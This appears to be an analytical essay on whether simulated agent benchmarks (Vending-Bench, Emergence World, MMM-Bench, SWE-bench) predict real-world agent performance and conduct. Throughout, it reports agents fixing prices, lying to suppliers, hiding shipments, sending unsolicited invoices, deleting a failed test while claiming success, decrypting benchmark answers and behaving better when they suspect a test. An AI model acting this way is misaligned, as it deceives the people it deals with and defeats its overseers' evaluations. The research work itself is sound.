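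There was no collusion in the September runs, which used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Andon Labs counted about thirty times that Opus 5.5 considered a price agreement and rejected it. All three models still lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

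The table sums up what Andon Labs found during the year.

| Model | Month | Price-fixing | Lies to suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Formed a cartel | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Joined some cartels | None found |
| GPT-5.5 | June | Never accepted an offer | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Started every cartel in five games | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Yes |
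| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it | None found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | Considered and rejected it about 30 times | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | None | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | September | None | Yes |

Opus 4.8 fixed prices but didn't lie, while Opus 5.5 lied but didn't fix prices, so a model's result on one kind of misconduct is a poor guide to its result on another.

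### "Even in a simulation"

Fable 5 provides the clearest evidence that some agents recognised the simulation. In one message, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In another, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". The newer Fable 5.2 recalled the published rules of Vending-Bench.

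These remarks show that the idea of a simulation had occurred to the model, but that idea may not have caused the misconduct. An agent may use the simulation as an excuse for something it would have done anyway, and Andon Labs describes such remarks as rationalisation. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Petersson still considered it unclear in August whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment.

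Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm. An evaluator could test this by offering the model the same fraud with and without an auditor in the simulation.

### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Agents in Vending-Bench are told that only their balance counts, which may encourage them to cheat. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes a simulated town where agents have no such overall goal. The town has more than 40 locations, live news and New York's current weather. Its agents keep diaries, remember their relationships and vote on proposals, which need 70% approval. They must earn energy through their actions or die. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents have at least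 120 tools, including ones for punching, intimidating and setting fires.

Emergence AI ran five towns of ten agents each for about 15 days. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same, and only the models differed.

| Model in the town | Crimes | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive on day 16 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All agents dead within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Town collapsed after about 4 days |
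| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven agents died, and crime then levelled off |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime still rising at the end |

Gemini's and Grok's towns both had about 46 crimes a day, and Gemini's total was far higher because its town lasted longer. Grok's agents turned to crime within four days, which counts against the explanation that the project's researchers gave in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the agents did so because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. GPT-5 Mini's agents were almost as law-abiding as Claude's, but they neglected to do what was necessary to stay alive, so a low crime count can reflect incompetence as well as restraint.

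Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the all-Claude town. Emergence AI concludes that safe agents can learn bad behaviour from others. The Claude agents may instead have been responding to threats and thefts, which never happened in the all-Claude town. Putting a single thief among nine Claude agents would help distinguish these explanations.

The figures come from one run of each town. Emergence AI says that other runs gave different numbers but the same general pattern, so the contrast between models is probably real. The study is much weaker evidence of how often agents would commit crimes in actual use, because its designers decided how scarce energy would be and gave the agents a tool for arson, which few employers would do. Emergence AI says it is not making causal claims about the models. But it also concludes that there appears to be no reliable way to constrain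 such behaviour by purely neural methods, which is far too broad a conclusion to draw from five small towns.

One agent in the study, Mira, began posting messages on a billboard to see whether they could influence the human operators, so it evidently had some idea that people outside the town were reading.

### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest recent figure. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

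The 96% counts how often the model suspected a test, so it doesn't measure how well the model can tell tests from real work. A model that wondered about tests in every conversation would reach 100% even if it couldn't tell the two apart. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how often the same model has the same suspicion during real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction. It had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and analysed both their tendency to distinguish tests from deployment and their ability to do so.

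*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during a test, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because awareness could make a safety result look better or worse than it should.

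Other tests suggest that the effect can go either way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison uses only one environment. If the result holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate how often it cheats by a factor of about five.

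Safety tests can also make agents look worse than they are in real use. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar real situations, such as how they respond to a warning or restriction. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

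Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised success rates substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered them. This may explain why peralice's line had such a strong effect, since "measures agent behaviour" hints at the objective. It also suggests a problem with Vending-Bench. An agent that thinks it tests business skill may conclude that lying to suppliers is allowed, while one that thinks it tests honesty may behave impeccably.

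Awareness of being tested also occurs in non-Western models and in tests that don't measure conduct. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI adds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so evaluators who rely on what a model writes may miss some signs of this awareness.

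### Three explanations for the lying

An agent that lies to a supplier in Vending-Bench may be treating the simulation as a game in which false quotes are allowed, like bluffs in poker. It may have a trained habit of raising whatever number it is told to raise. Or it may be generally disposed to deceive people when that is useful, in which case it would also deceive them in ordinary work.

All three explanations predict that an agent will lie in a simulation with a profit target, so we can't distinguish between them by running more simulated years of the same kind. They make different predictions for other settings.

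| Explanation | Simulated business with a profit target | Real business with a profit target | Real work without a target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing a game | Misconduct | Little misconduct | Little misconduct |
| Habit of maximising a score | Misconduct | Misconduct | Little misconduct |
| General disposition | Misconduct | Misconduct | Misconduct |

The game explanation fits Fable 5's remark about simulated customers, but it fits Opus 5.5 less well. If everything in the Arena were an allowed move, Opus 5.5 would have had no reason to turn down price agreements thirty times. A general disposition to deceive also doesn't explain why it refused to fix prices but gave false quotes. Training may have discouraged price-fixing but not false quotes.

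Evidence from outside business simulations also supports the explanation that agents are trying to get a high score. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. An agent can therefore cause trouble in the real world even if it is only trying to win a game.

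### Real money and real strangers

Bottleneck Labs has run two trials relevant to the middle column of the table. In the larger one, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models had 72 hours each. Every agent had its own Mac mini, a bank account containing $300, an e-mail address and an account with Stripe, a payment service. Its instructions were to make as much money as it could, starting immediately.

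Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audits public code projects. It sent free reports to project owners and offered them a paid audit. When its e-mail provider stopped it from sending more messages, it bought a subscription to another, which soon blocked it too. It then realised that Stripe would e-mail invoices for it, and sent 50 to strangers, for $12,350 in total. In its reasoning, it considered whether sending an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, and concluded that it was a legitimate sales action.

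Grok 4.5 sold résumé rewriting. It collected about 780 job seekers' e-mail addresses from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and one recipient complained publicly of getting about three e-mails a day. After reaching its own e-mail limit, Grok sent $81 in unsolicited invoices, bringing the total to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided every invoice.

The seven agents sent 2,797 e-mails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok paid itself. The true count of spam is probably somewhat lower than the 2,797 in Bottleneck Labs' headline, because its report card gives that number as the total of all e-mails sent. Not all the agents were aggressive. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, sent 20 sales messages for a website-repair service, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

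The trial shows that some agents will deceive and pester people when the people, bank accounts and e-mails are real. This is evidence against dismissing misconduct in Vending-Bench as harmless role play. But the agents may not have known that the people were real, because an unlocked computer, $300 and an order to get rich in three days look a lot like a test. Bottleneck Labs' account doesn't establish what each agent believed.

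One model accounted for more than 99% of the invoiced amount, and each model had only one run, so the total can't be used to estimate how AI agents in general behave. The trial also didn't include a simulated version of the same task, which would show whether Qwen invoices imaginary strangers more readily than real ones. That version would take few resources to run. It would also help to repeat the trial with a prompt that asks for honest work and sets no profit target. If the misconduct comes from a habit of maximising a score, there should be much less of it under that prompt.

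GPT-5.6 Sol allows a rough comparison because it took part in the July Arena and in both real trials. In the earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, it had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. When it couldn't get its advertising to work, it tried to raise the user count by spending $99.50 on a campaign for 50 testers that encouraged them to buy the app. It also sent unwanted e-mails to people who had tried an early version.

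But Sol also wrote to the founder of a patients' group to ask if it could advertise on the group's forum, and waited for his permission. The trick with the testers resembles the one with the $2.14 drinks because both raised the number the prompt had asked for. This only weakly supports the score explanation, because the two situations differed in much more than whether they were real.

For real work without a profit target, the best evidence comes from coding. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the research organisation Transluce's own use of coding agents. About 2% of sessions involved a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that all the tests had been converted.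 These agents had no balance to maximise, but finishing the task is also a kind of target, so the result doesn't cleanly separate habit from disposition.

A rate of 2% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's six cartels in six games because the units are different. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of lying in each negotiation and conducts 100 independent negotiations in a simulated year. The chance that it lies at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Reports that a model "lied to suppliers" should include how many chances it had to lie, because without that number its conduct in a simulation can't be compared with its conduct at work.

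### Abilities that count either way

Kapoor and colleagues respond to worries about evaluation awareness by arguing that a demonstrated ability counts whether or not the agent knew it was being tested. CRUX explicitly told its agent that publishing the iPhone app was a test, and Apple's store still accepted the app. Someone who wants early warning that agents can publish apps doesn't need to know whether the agent believed it was being tested.

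This is convincing for successes in tasks like that one, but less so for failures, since a model that recognises a test might hold back on purpose. Recognising a test can also let a model take a shortcut. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted the answers. That was impressive, but a correct answer obtained this way isn't evidence of skill at web research.

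The reply also doesn't cover how agents conduct themselves. CRUX's agent, whose instructions discouraged it from asking for help, invented a phone number. It might have asked for the number if it had thought it was working for an ordinary customer.

### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real past conversations. The evaluator removes the assistant's reply from a conversation and has a new model write its own. Because a real user wrote the request, it has the vagueness, typing errors and odd details of ordinary use. The evaluator can also choose conversations in which an earlier model behaved badly and check whether the new one does the same.

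The method works best for a single reply. If a new agent sends a different e-mail from the one in the record, nobody knows how the supplier would have answered, so a program or another model has to make up the rest. A long task therefore gradually turns back into a simulation. Past conversations also cover only situations that have already occurred in real use, which may not include a cartel offer from a rival agent.

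Hsu and Arnesen explain that OpenAI has also started to track the gap between its safety tests and real use directly. For each kind of decision, it finds comparable cases in both and subtracts one success rate from the other. The comparison works even if the model can tell it is being tested, but requires records of real use. Developers have those records, while outside evaluators such as Andon Labs mostly rely on simulations or on businesses they run themselves.

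## Do results from simulated worlds carry over to real operation?

Suppose one agent earns the most in a simulated year of running a shop. The direct way to find out whether it would also earn the most in a real shop is to give several agents the same job in both settings and compare their scores. Robotics researchers have made such comparisons, but for agents that run businesses, most of the evidence comes from single cases.

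### Right order, wrong scores

Imagine that five agents handle bookings at a real hotel and in two different simulations of it, with these success rates:

| Agent | Real hotel | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| B | 45% | 80% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| D | 20% | 60% | 15% |
| E | 15% | 50% | 45% |
| Average | 36% | 70% | 36% |

The Pearson correlation measures how close the agents' scores come to a straight line when one setting is plotted against the other. If x is an agent's simulated score, y is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then:

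Pearson r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relationship and −1 for a perfect falling line. For Simulation 1 it is 1,150 / √(1,000 × 1,370), or 0.98. For Simulation 2 it is 0.14.

The Spearman correlation uses only the agents' ranks. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks, n is the number of agents and there are no ties, then:

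Spearman ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Simulation 1 puts all five agents in the right order, so every d is 0 and the correlation is 1. In Simulation 2, the ranks are off by 2, 2, 2, 1 and 3 places. The squares add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/120, or −0.10.

Yet Simulation 2 gets the average exactly right, while Simulation 1 overstates it by 34 points. If a hotel has already decided to use an agent and only has to pick one, it should trust Simulation 1. But Simulation 1 would badly mislead a hotel that wants to know whether any agent is good enough, because agent A fails four in ten real guests, compared with one in ten in the simulation.

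Evaluators can correct for a simulation that consistently overstates real scores. The best-fitting line for Simulation 1 is real score = 1.15 × simulated score − 44.5, so a sixth agent that scored 75% in the simulation would probably succeed with about 42% of real guests. But fitting that line requires real scores for the first five agents, and the line may not hold for a sixth agent that is very different from them.

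### The robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared simulated and real robot navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They trained nine programs to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. They then set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory, made a 3D scan of the room and ran each program on the same routes in the scan and on the real floor. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

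With settings close to those of a 2019 navigation contest, success in simulation poorly predicted success in reality. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the Pearson correlation between the two was 0.18. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of programs ranked in the opposite order in reality.

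Part of the problem was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, and the programs had learned to use this to cut corners through space that a robot can't enter. The real robot's bumper made it stop. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and the number of swapped pairs fell to five. Recalculating the route-score correlations from the published averages gives 0.61 with sliding and 0.87 without, which supports the reported figures.

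The correction improved the simulator's ranking of the programs more than its estimate of their average score. The programs' average route score was 0.57 in reality, 0.67 in the original simulator and 0.52 in the corrected one, so the simulated average went from 0.10 too high to 0.05 too low.

The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and chose the best one using the same nine programs they used to calculate the correlations. New programs would be a fairer test. With only nine programs, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.844 correlation is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97. Still, the improvement is large and has a clear physical cause, so I expect much of it to hold for new programs.

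Making the simulator more realistic didn't necessarily improve its predictions. Real robots never move exactly as instructed, yet the simulator predicted their performance best when it included no random movement error, presumably because the simulated errors didn't resemble the real ones.

*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an even larger effect of matching the simulation to the job. It compared real robots' results on four tasks with results from two kinds of simulation. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with the real results, so higher scores tended to go with worse real performance. Scores from a simulation built to resemble the actual equipment had a correlation of 0.895. By the same logic, a good simulation of a vending machine in San Francisco could still be poor at predicting how well an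 agent would run a café.

Business simulations may have their own versions of wall-sliding, such as confusing a simulated supplier into offering a low price. If some agents find the shortcut and others don't, their ranking will be wrong as well as their earnings.

### Simulated tools and live ones

The closest equivalent for language-model agents is a comparison by Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *C-World*, a system first released as ToolGym. In its live mode, agents use test accounts to operate 5,571 tools from 204 real applications, including Gmail and GitHub. In its simulated mode, a language model writes each tool's reply using the tool's specification, a hand-made guide to that category of tool and a log of what has happened so far.

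Nine models attempted the same 50 tasks with simulated and live tools, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.883. Xi and colleagues conclude that the simulation can reliably replace live tools for evaluation. Their published scores support a narrower conclusion, because the live runs produced two rankings, one from the agents' first turn, before they received any feedback on their progress, and one from the finished tasks.

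| Model | Simulated rank | Live rank, first turn | Live rank, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Across the nine models, the simulated ranks have a Spearman correlation of 0.883 with the first-turn ranks (the squared rank differences sum to 14) but only 0.60 with the final live ranks (a sum of 48). With nine models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the first-turn correlation is significant.

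GPT-5.2 accounts for a third of that 48. It ranked first after one live turn but seventh at the end, because it tended to stop early on long tasks. The simulated ranking doesn't reflect this weakness, which matters to anyone who wants to use simulation to measure endurance. However, nine models and 50 tasks are too few to show that results from long tasks always carry over less well.

All nine models also scored higher in simulation than in live operation. Language models rated each agent's task completion on a ten-point scale, and the average was about 6.6 in simulation and 3.5 live. If the graders applied the scale the same way both times, the simulated tasks were much easier to complete.

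Xi and colleagues tested whether simulated tools can stand in for live ones, which is only part of whether results carry over to real operation. The tasks were artificial in both settings, and no customer or employer depended on the outcome. But the same agents did the same tasks in both settings, unlike in any of the business cases that follow.

### From Vending-Bench to an office fridge

Anthropic describes Project Vend as a way to see how the research on Vending-Bench carries over to the physical world. In the company's San Francisco office, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison's blog post *Project Vend* reproduces part of the agent's prompt, which shares a sentence about stocking popular products with the Vending-Bench 2 prompt. The shop wasn't entirely real, because the agent's e-mail tool couldn't reach outside suppliers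 and Andon Labs, which restocked the shelves, also secretly played the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell for $15 online, but the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, the agent announced that it would end the discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

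The original Vending-Bench couldn't have revealed this last weakness, because it simulated customers with a formula that didn't include requests for discounts. An agent could therefore do well there and still lose money to a persuasive customer. The office may have been an unusually hard test of this weakness, since Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

The simulation did give some warning of another problem. In the simulated business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported a $2 fee to the FBI. In the office, the newer Sonnet invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and repeatedly e-mailed Anthropic's security team when people questioned this. It returned to normal after deciding that it had all been an April Fools' joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.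 The two incidents look alike, but we can't tell from them whether such breakdowns are equally common in both settings.

The second phase went better. According to The Decoder, the project switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, expanded to New York and London, and became profitable. Anthropic also gave the agent reminders and payment links, which let it collect money before ordering, and put an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash in charge of it. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half.

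We can't tell which change made the shop profitable, because the models, tools, management and locations all changed. Newer models have also earned more in simulation, which is encouraging but weak evidence that simulated results carry over to real operation. Almost every test score has risen over the same period, so almost any test would appear to have predicted the improvement.

In June 2026, Petersson remarked that people could hardly run the office machine better. This is surprising, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn roughly four times as much in Vending-Bench 2 as the best model has. Perhaps a real office machine leaves much less room for skill than the simulated one, or perhaps the remark is too generous. To find out, a person would have to run the same machine under the same conditions.

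After running real vending machines, Andon Labs added difficulties to Vending-Bench 2, a correction much like Kadian and colleagues' turning off sliding in their simulator. Kadian and colleagues then checked that their change improved the simulator's predictions, but Andon Labs' description of the new version includes no such check.

### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The café's agent, Mona, received a lease, a budget and full authority to run the business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented the café's first two weeks as a success, but the café reportedly lost about $6,000 in two months.

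Both reports could be accurate, since a busy café can still lose money after paying for rent, staff and stock. But the loss doesn't show that the agent managed badly, because a new café with a human manager might have lost as much. Similarly, a visit like SFGate's to the San Francisco shop in September 2026 can show how the shop looks to a customer, but not how another agent would have run it.

### Fifteen businesses without a profit

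Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, solves part of this problem by having several agents start businesses at the same time. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a payment service and web hosting. The agents chose what to sell, but they could not send unsolicited messages, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

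All 15 businesses lost money. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published sales and losses.

| Model | Sales | Total revenue | Average loss | Average spending | Revenue per dollar spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $342 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $282 | $0.09 |

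An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three. Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs commented that Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

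The pessimism may have been justified over such a short period. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same number of clicks and average order, Fable's revenue would have been about $1,640. Its five businesses spent about $1,710, so they would still have made a small loss before the cost of filling the extra orders.

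A real owner might accept a loss in the first three days to find out what sells. Fable's funeral-programme business had the highest revenue of the 15, at $338, and also the largest loss, at $503. 77 hours is too short to tell whether it was a bad business or a promising one with high starting costs. Scoring on profit alone penalizes spending money to find out.

Luck also affects the results. Andon Labs lists the result of each business, so readers can estimate the margins of error. Astra's average lead over Fable was $113, or about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would have been $128. Astra's lead over Neon was about 3.1 standard errors, which is harder to explain by chance.

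A longer trial would give early spending time to pay off. Andon Labs could also list an idle business on the leaderboard for comparison, or charge a daily fee as Vending-Bench 2 does. The seven agents run by Bottleneck Labs made no real sales in 72 hours either, so a few days may be too short for most agents to build a business from nothing.

### Why there is still no correlation

MMM-Bench can be compared only loosely with the simulated results, because only one of its three models, Fable 5.2, appears among the Vending-Bench 2 results described earlier. The results do include models closely related to the other two, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. If we substitute these, the order in simulation is Gemini, GPT, Claude. The order by real profit is GPT, Claude, Gemini, and by real revenue it is Claude, Gemini, GPT. The Spearman correlation between the simulated order and each real order is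 −0.5.

That number means very little. Three models can finish in only six orders, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six. A relative is also a different model, and two relatives' balances can be far apart, as with Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7.

The jobs also differ. The simulated agents stocked one vending machine for a year, while those in MMM-Bench had to invent a business and find customers within 77 hours. The two sets of agents also used different scaffolds and tools. Project Vend's agents had captive customers in an office, and the café has staff and rent. If the results disagreed, we couldn't tell whether the simulation had failed to predict real performance or running a website takes different skills from running a vending machine.

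### A paired experiment

Andon Labs could properly compare simulated and real results using vending machines, because it already has both the simulation and the real machines. It could test 16 models on 16 similar office machines over four periods of four weeks. Each model would run one machine per period and switch to a different one for the next. This would give each model four real runs, and no model's result would depend on one good location.

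The prompt, scaffold, tools, starting money and choice of products would be the same in both settings, and the simulated runs would also last four weeks. Customers wouldn't know which model was in charge. At the end of each period, staff would restore the original stock and cash so that one agent's mistakes didn't affect the next agent's results.

The designers could use the machines' past sales to set prices and demand in the simulation. They should then stop adjusting the simulation and publish its scores before the real trial begins. This would avoid the weakness in the navigation study, which chose its best settings using the programs it was testing.

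A correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.93 with 16 models and about 0.34 to 0.95 with ten. The published result should include the average error in dollars as well as both correlations, since a simulation could rank the agents well and still predict a profit for machines that lose money.

Three extra machines would help interpret the earnings: one with no active manager, one run by a simple program that reorders whatever sold last week, and one run by an experienced person. The analysis should also check whether the simulation predicts real profits better than a general index of model ability does. ForecastBench-Sim was barely a better predictor than such an index. If the business simulation is no better, a company could choose a model using the index instead.

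At $500 each, the 64 real runs would need $32,000 in starting money, plus wages for the people who restock the machines. Much of the starting money would come back as cash or unsold stock. An online version might be cheaper. At MMM-Bench's average loss of $183 per business, 16 models running five businesses each would lose about $15,000, not counting model fees. But every agent would have to sell the same product, because otherwise a lucky idea could affect the results more than good management. Someone would also have to build a convincing simulation of people who click on advertisements.

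Either version should also record lies, broken promises and refused refunds in both settings. The same runs would then show whether agents that deceive simulated suppliers also deceive real ones.

The vending trial would take 16 weeks, and by then developers would probably have replaced several of the models. The ranking would soon be out of date, but the fitted line between simulated and real profits might still hold. Andon Labs could test this by using the line to predict the earnings of two or three newer models and then having each run a real machine.

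## Do tool-use and coding scores carry over to real work?

Paired comparisons are much easier in coding than in vending, because automated tests can check a patch and the project's maintainers can then judge whether they would accept the same patch. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, made this comparison with patches for SWE-bench Verified.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

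METR recruited four active maintainers (the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR used the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests reject good work.

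The maintainers knew that some of the patches came from people, but not which ones. They may have guessed some, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the human patches were already part of the projects. They also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favours the agents.

Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all of these before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% in this review. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% reaches 50% of the human level. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. METR concludes that even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

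Without the adjustment, the published figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed. The human rate of 68% is based on 47 patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty, but even 55% would be well above the agents' rate.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether that project has stricter standards or just a stricter reviewer.

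METR found little sign that the tests reject good work. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one of those issues. This sample was small and not random, and the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's engineers found overly strict tests much more often, but they looked only at tasks that o3 had trouble solving.

### Good tests, bad code

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, and some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

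The mix of faults changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 tasks, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had basic functional faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tasks as Opus 4, but its code was substantially worse by the maintainers' standards.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

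| Model | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to maintainers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when tests judge the patches and ties for last when maintainers do. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't differ much in length. The drop from more than half an hour to a few minutes is too large to dismiss, but differences of two or four minutes between models could easily be noise. The test scores therefore clearly overestimated how many patches maintainers would accept, and they may have ranked the models wrongly too.

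METR doesn't claim that these agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions could plausibly have prevented many of the complaints about style, too. But feedback doesn't always help, since CRUX's research agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the 24-point gap between benchmark scores and acceptance may not apply to scores published now. METR has only weak evidence on whether the gap was growing. Benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had led the field at their release.

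### A benchmark that asks about merging

Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a code change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should use this standard and that correct code is now the minimum.

FrontierCode gives an agent a real project and one issue to work on by itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page on the version before the current one, describes two kinds of grading. Hidden tests check the patch, as in SWE-bench, and maintainers write criteria for each task. The criteria cover whether the code behaves correctly, keeps existing features working, builds cleanly, and follows the project's conventions.

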